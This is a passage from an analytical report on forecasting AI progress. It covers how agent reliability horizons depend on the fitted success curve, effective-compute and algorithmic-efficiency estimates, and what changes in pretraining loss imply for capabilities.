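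The model would also explain why METR found almost identical doubling times for the two horizons, 212 days at 50% and 213 at 80%. Halving the hazard doubles the horizon at every success rate. But as Ord pointed out, this is true of any curve if the hazard falls by the same factor throughout, so the matching doubling times don't favour a constant hazard.

He did not run a formal statistical test, and the results for people already looked different. People succeeded about half the time on tasks that took an hour and a half. Under a constant hazard, their success rate would be 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%.

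### A risk that falls as the task goes on

Gus Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data in January with the Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change over the course of a task. It adds one number, *k*, to Ord's formula, making the chance of success 2^(−(*t*/*T*₅₀)^*k*). The hazard is constant when *k* is 1 and rises when *k* is higher, as it does for a car part that wears out. When *k* is below 1, the hazard falls, so anything that gets through the early stages will probably keep going. With *k* at 0.6, the hazard per minute drops by about a quarter each time the length doubles.

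Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but he found no link between a model's size and its *k*. Ord accepted the result twelve days later in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. He puts the typical *k* for AI agents at about 0.6.

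The ratio between the 50% and 99% horizons is now the constant-hazard ratio raised to the power 1/*k*. With *k* = 0.6, that is 69 to the power 1.67, or about 1,160. The agent with a one-hour 50% horizon therefore has a 99% horizon of about 3 seconds, compared with 52 seconds under constant hazard.

If the 50% horizon stays fixed, a falling hazard makes tasks longer than that horizon more reliable and shorter tasks less reliable, because a hazard that is lower later must be higher at the start. The ratio also depends heavily on the exact value of *k*. At 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range, it is only 1/110.

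The human figures are a reason to doubt the Weibull curve for very short tasks. With *k* at 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, it gives 22% success at 12 hours, which agrees well with what Ord saw. But it also gives a 99% horizon of less than a tenth of a second, which can't be right for skilled professionals. METR notes that people often failed its tasks for irrelevant reasons, and such failures could distort the curve.

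It is also unclear whether any agent's risk of failing in the next minute really falls as it works. METR's data record whether each run succeeded but not when it failed, so the curve compares different tasks of different lengths. Hamilton acknowledges that length and difficulty are almost inseparable in these data. Ord had already pointed out in 2025 that mixing easy and hard tasks can make this risk appear to fall.

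Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half of its tasks and 15 minutes on the other half, with a constant hazard on each. Its overall 50% horizon is 45 minutes and its 99% horizon is 25 seconds, which is 1/110 as long, compared with 1/69 if all tasks had the same constant hazard. The long tasks it completes are mostly of the easy kind, so its hazard appears to fall over time even though the agent never becomes more reliable within a task.

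### Curves that agree in the middle

METR's own curve, which statisticians call log-logistic, is a third candidate. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the slope β averaged roughly 0.6 on the original suite, which means that each doubling of task length divides the odds by 1.8. (That *k* is also about 0.6 is a coincidence.)

At 99% success, the natural logarithm of the odds is 4.6. Dividing by 0.6 gives 7.7 halvings of task length, so the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of the 50% horizon. The same calculation puts the 80% horizon at a fifth of the 50% horizon, in line with what *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported.

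| Success rate required | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, β = 0.6 | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/7 |
| 90% | 1/7 | 1/13 | 1/23 |
| 99% | 1/69 | 1/200 | 1/1,160 |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 1/2,900 | 1/54,000 |

The curves differ so much at 99% because each extrapolates from results in the middle of the range, where the curves are hard to tell apart. These are the curves' predictions for an agent with a one-hour horizon.

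| Task length | Constant hazard | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.9% | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| 10 minutes | 89% | 83% | 79% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 23% | 20% |

For tasks of ten minutes to four hours, the log-logistic and Weibull curves stay within four points of each other, but at one minute the Weibull failure rate is twice the log-logistic one. Hamilton found that each curve was the better fit for seven models, with the log-logistic fitting slightly better overall. When METR tested a range of curves in March on tasks left out of the fit, these two again did about equally well.

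Ord reports that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the log-logistic, but the average values in the table make it about a sixth as long. Hamilton mentions gaps of 10 and 100 times, but his text gives the success rate as 99.9% for both, so one of those rates must be a mistake. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, though he regards 99% horizons as "deeply uncertain" either way. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the curves apart where failure rates are around 0.01%.

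### From ratios to dates

If all horizons double at the same pace, the ratio between two of them determines how long the shorter one will take to reach the longer one's current length. The 99% horizon has to double log₂(69), or 6.1, times to reach today's 50% horizon under a constant hazard, and log₂(1,160), or 10.2, times under the Weibull curve.

The table uses doubling times of 3.6 months, from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, and about seven months, the long-run figure in METR (2026). December 2026 is the starting point for the dates.

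| Curve | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 6.1 | 22 months (October 2028) | 43 months (July 2030) |
| Log-logistic | 7.7 | 28 months (April 2029) | 54 months (June 2031) |
| Weibull | 10.2 | 37 months (January 2030) | 71 months (November 2032) |

The choice of curve moves the date by 15 months at the faster pace and by more than two years at the slower one.

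A forecaster can adjust the number of doublings for other task lengths. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours today, and a company wants 99% success on one-hour tasks. One hour is four halvings below 16, so the horizon must double another 2.1 times under a constant hazard or 6.2 times under the Weibull. At 3.6 months per doubling, the company would wait about 8 months under the constant hazard or 22 months under the Weibull.

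The required success rate matters too. Accepting 98% instead of 99% saves one doubling (about four months) under a constant hazard and 1.7 doublings (about six months) under the Weibull. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 12 months under a constant hazard and 20 under the Weibull. At a seven-month doubling time, Ord's original rule of thumb was two more years for each extra nine of reliability. With *k* at 0.6, it would be more than three years.

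All of this assumes that the ratio is known, but it isn't, even for a single well-studied model. METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, and its 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes. On a log-logistic curve, going from the 50% horizon to the 99% horizon takes 3.3 times as many halvings as going from 50% to 80%. Here that is 11 halvings, which gives a 99% horizon of 19 seconds.

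METR attributes the shallow curve for Opus 4.6 to agents' occasional failures on very easy tasks. Such failures would be nearly impossible under a steeper log-logistic curve, so the fitted curve slopes gently. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell to nine hours. The 99% horizon on the new curve would be about four minutes.

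Errors in the human times have a similar effect. If a task takes an hour but METR lists it as five minutes, a failure on it makes the agent look unreliable at short tasks. METR's rough correction for this lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes and raises the 80% horizon slightly, which implies a 99% horizon of about 70 seconds. Assuming a constant hazard and the original 50% horizon of 12 hours gives a 99% horizon of ten minutes. Estimates of the same model's 99% horizon therefore range from 19 seconds to ten minutes, a difference of five doublings, or 18 months at the faster pace.

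High reliability may take longer still to reach on real work. Naam calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 times as long as those on Google's internal tasks. If the same factor applied at 99%, it would add more than five doublings, or 19 months at the faster pace.

### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

METR considers its present task suite unfit for measuring 99% horizons. It estimates that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. If each range spanned one doubling, covering one minute to 17 hours would take ten ranges and 3,000 tasks, 13 times as many as METR has. Very short tasks are also harder to design and to time.

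Measuring a 99% horizon would require tasks that are almost free of mistakes. If 2% of the tasks were broken or unfair, METR could estimate every model's 99% horizon to be zero. The same flaws would hardly affect the 50% horizon.

METR nevertheless expects the true horizon at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50% and 80% are similar. This is reasonable if progress stretches the whole curve without changing its shape, and Hamilton gives some support for that, having found no link between size and *k*. But METR reads both horizons off one fitted curve, so the similarity of their trends is weaker evidence than it seems.

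A change in shape could move the date considerably. If *k* rose from 0.6 to 0.9 while the 50% horizon stayed on trend, the wait at the faster pace would shorten from 37 months to 24. If *k* fell to the human value of 0.37, the wait would lengthen to 59 months. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a *k* closer to the human value, because its 50% horizon was excellent and its 80% horizon only average. Hamilton's estimate of its *k* was close to those for other AI agents, which puzzled Ord, though he suspects noise.

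None of the three curves includes the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes. If the stretch is also flat at high success rates, an agent that becomes 99% reliable at two-minute tasks will need only a little more improvement to be 99% reliable at 30-minute tasks. On the smooth trend, the same step would take 14 months at the faster pace.

### Half the tasks or half the attempts

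In METR's results for GPT-5, the agent always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its time horizon and always failed at another third, so a 50% success rate does not mean an even chance on every task. Even six successes in six runs show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate on that task is below 39%.

If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, and someone could recognise a correct result, seven attempts would be enough for 99% success. With GPT-5's results, the success rate would level off at about two thirds, even with more attempts.

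Choosing the right tasks could help more. In the earlier example of mixed tasks, the agent's 99% horizon was 25 seconds overall but three and a half minutes on the easier kind. A company that could tell the two kinds apart in advance would have 99% reliability on the easier tasks about 11 months sooner at the faster pace. The agents may not be much help with this. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports that agents' ability to tell which tasks they will solve has stagnated.

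## Compute-equivalents

Success rates, ratings and time horizons describe what an AI system can do. Forecasters can also measure what a company put into building it, such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is usually written as a power of ten, so a run of 10²⁵ operations uses ten times as much as one of 10²⁴. The training compute of leading language models has been growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of charts updated in November 2026.

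Raw compute leaves out improvements in method, so effective compute multiplies it by the method's advantage over an older one. Suppose the older method needs 10²⁵ operations to reach some benchmark score and the new one needs 10²⁴. The new method's advantage is tenfold, which counts as a gain of one order of magnitude. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations using the new method then has an effective compute of 10²⁶, because the older method would need that many operations to match it. This assumes that the advantage is still tenfold in the larger run, which is often wrong.

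The idea goes back to Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They found that a 2019 design needed 1/44 of the operations to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. They then asked how much more efficient it was to train the leading models of 2018 than to scale up 2012 models to the same capability, with more compute and data and "some tuning, but nothing more clever than that". The largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold by 2018 and efficiency had risen 25-fold, so they estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold, though they considered this more speculative than the rest of their paper. The factor of 44 also depends on when AlexNet's training is counted as finished. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its makers had stopped there, the factor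 would have been 30.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) applies the same reasoning to techniques that developers add after the main training. It defines a technique's compute-equivalent gain as *C*′ ÷ *C*, where *C* is the training compute of a model that uses the technique and *C*′ is the estimated training compute that a model without it would need to perform as well. For example, Toolformer, a small model that learned to use tools such as a calculator, beat GPT-3 on some mathematics and factual benchmarks with about a twentieth of the training compute, a gain of more than 20.

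The compute-equivalent gain depends on the task. Training a model on examples of people following instructions improved instruction following as much as increasing compute by a factor of more than 3,900, but gave no gain on many other language benchmarks.

### Adding up chips, money and ideas

Like a time horizon, effective compute has a true zero. It also combines different kinds of progress in one calculation. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to fitting the software to the hardware and 8 to better data. These factors multiply to 600, and their orders of magnitude add up to 2.8.

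Forecasters can also project the inputs, since companies plan data centres and chip purchases years ahead. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Ajeya Cotra's early forecast of transformative AI converted expected algorithmic progress into extra training compute and gave a median date of 2050. Later models by Tom Davidson and Epoch AI also used this combined measure, called effective compute, for the gap between automating 20% of tasks and all of them. AI companies have also used multiples of effective compute in their safety policies to decide when a model needs new tests.

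A projection can still fail because training compute may not keep growing at its current rate. Epoch AI reports that the compute of leading training runs grows 5-fold a year, while the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. A leading run's share of that computing power therefore doubles every year. If the share were 1% today, it would reach 100% in under seven years.

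Multiplying separate gains also overstates progress when the gains overlap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested a set of improvements to language models one at a time. The individual gains multiplied to 21.7, but the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with typical methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data alone gave a 12-fold gain and better model designs alone gave a 3.7-fold gain, which multiply to about 44. The two together gave about a 15-fold gain over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

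*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also warns of double counting. Suppose a company doubles its chips, and the share of their capacity it uses falls from 60% to 40% before its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company now performs twice as many operations as before, but a forecaster who records both a doubling of compute and a 1.5-fold gain from the engineers' work will count a threefold increase.

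### What a factor of ten buys

A forecaster who expects effective compute to grow a thousandfold still has to work out what the models will be able to do. Data from Ho and colleagues can be used to estimate this in terms of time horizon. In their data, a model's score on the capability index rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and the logarithm of METR's time horizon rises roughly linearly with the score. Together, the two fits imply that ten times the effective compute gives a time horizon about four times as long.

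The factor of four is rough, because Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of compute from only three families of Meta's Llama models. The factor ranges from 2.8 to 5.5 depending on the family. This difference compounds, so a millionfold rise in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by a factor of between 450 and 27,000.

The exchange rate is just as uncertain for past progress. In the AI Futures Project's model, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is a 10,000-fold gain in effective compute. On the index of Ho and colleagues, the two models are 1.05 units apart, which corresponds to a gain of about 500-fold, or between 190-fold and 6,300-fold depending on which Llama family is used for the conversion.

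The two models came out 29 months apart, so effective compute grew about 45-fold a year by the first estimate and 13-fold by the second. A forecaster who expects some change after another 10,000-fold gain would predict it in 29 months at the faster pace and 43 months at the slower one. She should take the threshold and the pace from the same source, since mixing sources can move the date by more than a year.

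Ryan Greenblatt converts effective compute into labour in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*. He guesses that, once AIs match top human experts, each further tenfold increase in effective compute gives three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a 20-fold better rank among human professionals. An AI that ranked as the 1,000th-best software engineer would become the 50th-best.

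Greenblatt's median guess is that effective compute would grow by six orders of magnitude in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. That would mean roughly a thousand times as many copies, working four times as fast. He starts with 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, equivalent to a million researchers, and ends with 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, equivalent to four billion. Their rank would improve by a factor of 64 million, putting them far beyond the best human. Small changes to the guess compound over six factors of ten. If each factor of ten doubled the number of copies rather than tripling it, the number would grow by a factor of 64 instead of 729.

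He thinks rank understates progress beyond the human range, and generally prefers to count in standard deviations, which measure how far people spread around the average. He puts a factor of ten at about 1.2 standard deviations. That is not equivalent to the 20-fold gain in rank, because its effect on rank depends on where someone starts. In a profession of two million people whose ability follows a bell curve, it would lift someone from about 317,000th place to 28,000th, an 11-fold improvement, and the 2,700th-best person to 27th, a 100-fold improvement.

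Greenblatt's main evidence comes from exams. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, scores rose by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the law school admission test and 1.9 on advanced calculus. He estimates that effective compute rose 10 to 30-fold between the two models, so a tenfold increase corresponded to roughly one standard deviation. OpenAI's reasoning models gave similar results. Scores on programming and mathematics contests rose by about one standard deviation with o1 and again with o3, and OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1.

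Two other comparisons give higher figures. The Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests 2 to 4 standard deviations for each factor of ten, though this estimate compares different moments within one training run, which can make progress look faster than it is. The correlation between brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6, but people with larger brains may differ in other ways that raise their scores.

Greenblatt's forecast is about AI researchers better than any human, and none of this evidence covers that case. The exams measure differences among ordinary candidates, and he acknowledges that returns could fall sharply just beyond the level of the best people. He describes the post as more speculative than his usual work. His figures help show what a forecast of "six orders of magnitude" would have to mean, but they are too imprecise to predict when anything will happen.

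### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers also disagree about how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Using language models from 2012 to 2023, Anson Ho and co-authors estimated in 2024 that the compute needed had fallen threefold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a similar figure of 3.5-fold. The later index by Ho and colleagues has a central estimate of sixfold, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold across the Llama families.

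Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects these estimates and adds one by Aaron Scher for 2023 to 2025. For a series of scores on a benchmark index, Scher traced how the smallest training run that reached each score shrank over time. The median rate was 16-fold a year, while an average weighted by his confidence in each score was close to 60-fold. Excluding two models that used unusually large amounts of compute lowered the average to 44-fold but left the median unchanged.

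| Estimate | Improvement per year | Time to gain a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57-fold | 5.1 years |
| Ho and others in 2024 | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, from the index | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | 10 months |
| Scher, average without two models | 44-fold | 7 months |
| Scher, weighted average | 60-fold | 7 months |

All the data behind the table end in 2025 or earlier. Anson Ho's own best guess in the Epoch AI article is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Gaining a factor of ten from algorithms alone would take 3.3 years at the low end of that range and 7 months at the high end.

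Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher's figures describe catch-up progress, or how quickly others can repeat an existing result with less compute. Frontier progress is the extent to which better methods help the leading developer do something new. Catch-up can be much faster because a small model can learn from a large one's answers, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, although someone had to train the larger model first.

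Short gaps between releases can also produce absurd rates of improvement. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, compute efficiency would improve 244-million-fold. More likely, the two companies' methods already differed in quality.

The catch-up rate is the right measure for predicting when many developers will be able to build a model as capable as today's best. If the best model took 10²⁶ operations to train, a model trained with 10²⁴ could match it after 20 months if the catch-up rate is 16-fold a year, or after just over four years if it is threefold. The catch-up rate is probably too high for predicting what the leading companies will build next. But researchers cannot observe the frontier rate directly, because it depends on how an old method would have performed with far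 more compute than anyone used with it.

Gundlach and colleagues found a deeper problem with any yearly rate, which is that an algorithm's advantage can grow with the amount of compute used. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), and 1/29 to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, an early Transformer's advantage was 352-fold. A company that adopted the Transformer in 2017 and then only bought more chips would therefore appear to make algorithmic progress every year.

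The rate also depends on which older method is the reference. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger models that all use the same improved version of the Transformer. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to the standard Transformer, because it is always twice the standard Transformer's efficiency.

The experiments were small, and Epoch AI points out that the results were extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. But if the pattern holds, forecasters can't project compute and algorithms separately, because slower growth in training compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress.

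### When the old method never gets there

All of these multiples depend on the older method being able to reach the same result with enough compute. If its score levels off at 60% however much compute it gets, and a new method scores 70%, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is infinite, even though its score is only ten percentage points higher.

Hernandez and Brown point out that if you go back far enough, the alternative to a clever algorithm is searching every possibility, and almost any success is an astronomical gain over that. For such cases they recommend showing the whole curve of performance against compute instead of a single multiple.

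The problem also came up when a forecaster suggested, in a published exchange with a reader, that a new paradigm might bring massive progress without much growth in effective compute. The reader thought this was impossible by definition, since any rise in capability counts as a rise in effective compute, and asked whether the real answer was infinity. The forecaster replied that it depends on which paradigm is used as the reference. If each doubling of compute came to add as much capability as a thousandfold increase does now, a tenfold efficiency gain under the new paradigm would be worth ten orders of magnitude under the old one. "Ten times" and "ten billion times" would both correctly describe the same progress, so forecasters who use effective compute have to name their reference method and keep to it.

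### Compute after training

Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses each time it answers. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, asking a model to reason step by step gave a compute-equivalent gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, but each answer took about ten times as much compute. Generating 100 solutions and submitting the most promising gave a gain of more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark, with 200 times as much compute per answer.

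Suppose a company spends $100 million training a model and $10 million running it. A new method cuts the training cost to $10 million but makes every answer ten times as expensive, so running the model costs $100 million. The compute-equivalent gain is 10, but the total is still $110 million. With ten times as many users, the new method would cost about five times as much as the old one. For someone who needs only a few answers, such as a criminal looking for a flaw in a bank's software, the running cost hardly matters and the full factor of 10 applies.

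More compute at run time cannot always replace better training. On METR's tasks, GPT-4o's time horizon levels off at around ten minutes however long it runs, while GPT-5's exceeds two hours. Measured in run-time compute, GPT-5's advantage on a two-hour task is infinite, because no amount of extra compute would let GPT-4o match it.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, makes the training figure harder to interpret. *METR Time Horizons* notes that reinforcement learning has raised capabilities while using only a fraction of total training compute, so its benefits look like gains from better algorithms. Epoch AI adds that companies began to use more reinforcement learning, more run-time compute and longer written reasoning within the same few months, so their effects are hard to separate. Companies also publish little about how much compute they use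 after the main training.

The apparent efficiency may not last. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. The next tenfold increase raises the total by 83%, and the one after that multiplies it by 5.5. Even if each increase improved the model equally, the first would look almost entirely like algorithmic progress and the third mostly like extra compute.

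## Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen after the first stage of training, so lower is better. It measures the result of that training rather than the compute a company puts into it. OpenAI published its own loss record in November 2026, and METR calculated that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since February than before. This doesn't mean that AI abilities grew seven times faster, and the indices of Epoch AI and METR suggest that they didn't.

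### From probabilities to perplexity

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and it does the same for the other tokens in the sentence. The cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities.

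Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 12.5%, "like" 50% and "chocolate" 25%. The negative natural logarithms are 2.08, 0.69 and 1.39, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.39. The perplexity is *e* to that power, which is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

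*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) introduces the measure through the equivalence between good prediction and good compression. A computer can store probable tokens in short codes and improbable ones in long codes, so better predictions make a smaller file. Dividing the log-perplexity by ln 2 gives the number of bits per token, which is two in the example. Log-perplexity is therefore a ratio scale when it measures file size, and cutting it from 2.08 to 1.39 shrinks the file by a third. The same improvement halves the perplexity, from 8 to 4, so the multiple depends on whether one reports perplexity or its logarithm.

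Loss also depends on confidence, and *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always more accurate. Suppose model A always gives the correct token a probability of 60%. Its top choice is always right, and its loss is 0.51. Model B gives the correct token a probability of 99% nine times out of ten, but only 20% the tenth time, when it gives another token a higher probability. B's top choice is wrong 10% of the time, but its loss is only 0.17.

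### A floor above zero

No model can reach a loss of zero on real text, because the earlier words don't fully determine the later ones. Suppose that at some point in a program, programmers name a variable "count" 80% of the time and "total" 20% of the time, and nothing earlier in the code shows which they will choose. The best possible model assigns those same probabilities, and its average loss is 0.50. A more confident model that assigns 90% to "count" and 10% to "total" has a loss of 0.54, and a less confident one that assigns 50% to each has a loss of 0.69.

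This minimum is the entropy of the text, and averaging it over all tokens gives the floor. A model's loss can fall below the floor on a particular passage by luck, or because the passage was in its training data, but not on new text in the long run. Researchers can only estimate the floor for real text, and the size of any percentage improvement depends on their estimate.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and a much later model reached about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The table shows the size of that cut, and of a hypothetical further cut to 0.69, after subtracting various invented floors from each loss.

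| Assumed floor | Cut from 0.99 to 0.76 | Cut from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 59% | 44% |

The later model looks about a quarter better than GPT-3.5 if the loss has no floor, but if the floor is 0.6, it has eliminated more than half of the loss that any model could eliminate.

### OpenAI's thirteen models

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. He therefore considers progress in prediction key to understanding progress in AI. His post of 22 November gives the log-perplexity of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own codebase. The company keeps this "held-out" set out of the training data. The scores are for base models, which have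 been through pretraining but not later stages of training.

GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly any better almost three years later. The loss began to fall with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2, and an internal model's was lower still. OpenAI says a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68.

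These differences look small when converted back into probabilities. On a geometric average, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, GPT-4 gave it 40%, and the model with a loss of 0.76 gave it 47%, which is 1.26 times GPT-3.5's figure. But the advantage compounds with every token, so over a passage of 100 tokens the later model gives the correct text a probability about ten billion times as high as GPT-3.5 does. Both multiples are correct, but a forecaster could not have predicted new mathematics from either.

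Even the comparison between OpenAI's own models may be flawed. The company changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.90 per token on a text of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 900. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 900 longer tokens, an equally good model will have a loss of 1.00 per token. Without a correction, this change could hide real progress. Measuring loss per character would avoid the problem.

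Loss also depends on the training data. Patel and Han did not compare their small models by loss on a fixed text, because they had trained the models on different data. A company that adds more code to its training data will probably lower its loss on code, even if the model gets no better at anything else. Raschka mentions that pretraining teams adjust the share of code, among other things.

### Seven times faster

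Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They left out the internal model and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

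An accelerating fall in loss is surprising. Under standard scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same percentage of the remaining loss above the floor, so steady growth in compute should produce smaller and smaller falls.

Subtracting a floor from the loss leaves the ratio of 7.1 unchanged, just as moving the zero of a capability index does. Measuring the trend in other units does change the ratio. If the loss is 0.90 before the break and 0.80 after it, perplexity falls 6.4 times as fast after the break as before. Measured as a percentage of the loss, the decline is 8 times as fast with no floor and nearly 11 times as fast with a floor of 0.6.

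Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities, in a little over five months at the faster pace and in more than three years at the slower one. The faster pace can't last indefinitely. If the floor were 0.6, loss would reach it in about a year at that pace.

### Loss and ability come apart

If lower loss brought a proportional gain in ability, capability indices should have shown a sharp break in early 2026. Techkoll, citing a METR note of 5 December, reports no such break in Epoch AI's index or METR's Capability Index. Anthropic's internal index did accelerate, but METR dated that change to October 2025 and estimated it at a factor of 1.9.

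The opposite happened in 2024, when Epoch AI's index began rising nearly twice as fast. nostalgebraist traces that change to OpenAI's models. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, their index score rose from 125.8 to 152.0, while their loss hardly changed.

The same is true of individual models. The losses below and the scores on Anthropic's version of the index come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The last column gives Epoch AI's own scores.

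| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart on Anthropic's index, although their losses differ by no more than 0.002. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3 but scores below o1 and o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

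Even without the reasoning models, the index doesn't rise by a fixed amount for each drop in loss. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the loss fell by 0.08 and Epoch AI's index rose by about 7 points, or 0.9 points for each 0.01 of loss. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the loss fell by about 0.027 and the index rose by about 9 points, or 3.3 for each 0.01. These rates are rough because the older models' index scores are very uncertain and later stages of training also improved. But a forecaster using the first rate in 2023 would have expected GPT-4.5 to score only two to three points higher than GPT-4o.

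"Seven times faster" is therefore a finding about loss, and forecasting abilities from it requires knowing which abilities appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, commented on OpenAI's chart that no one on Earth had "predicted which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". OpenAI linked a loss of 0.76 to mathematical breakthroughs after they had happened. It has said in advance that it expects "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70, but that phrase is too vague to make a good test.

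### Why did the two diverge?

Part of the answer is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and teaches models to reason at length. OpenAI says that such reasoning does not reduce perplexity. The indices measure the finished model, so they include the gains from reinforcement learning. This accounts well for 2024 and 2025, when o1 and o3 improved greatly with almost no change in loss. It doesn't fully explain 2026, when faster progress in pretraining should have added to those gains and made the indices rise faster, unless the gains from reinforcement learning slowed at about the same time.

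METR's December note, by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggests a possible explanation for both years: models differ both in how well they predict each token and in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that uses additional tokens better can score higher on benchmarks with little change in loss. The balance between these two abilities has varied over time in OpenAI's models, and both indices let models use as many output tokens as are useful.

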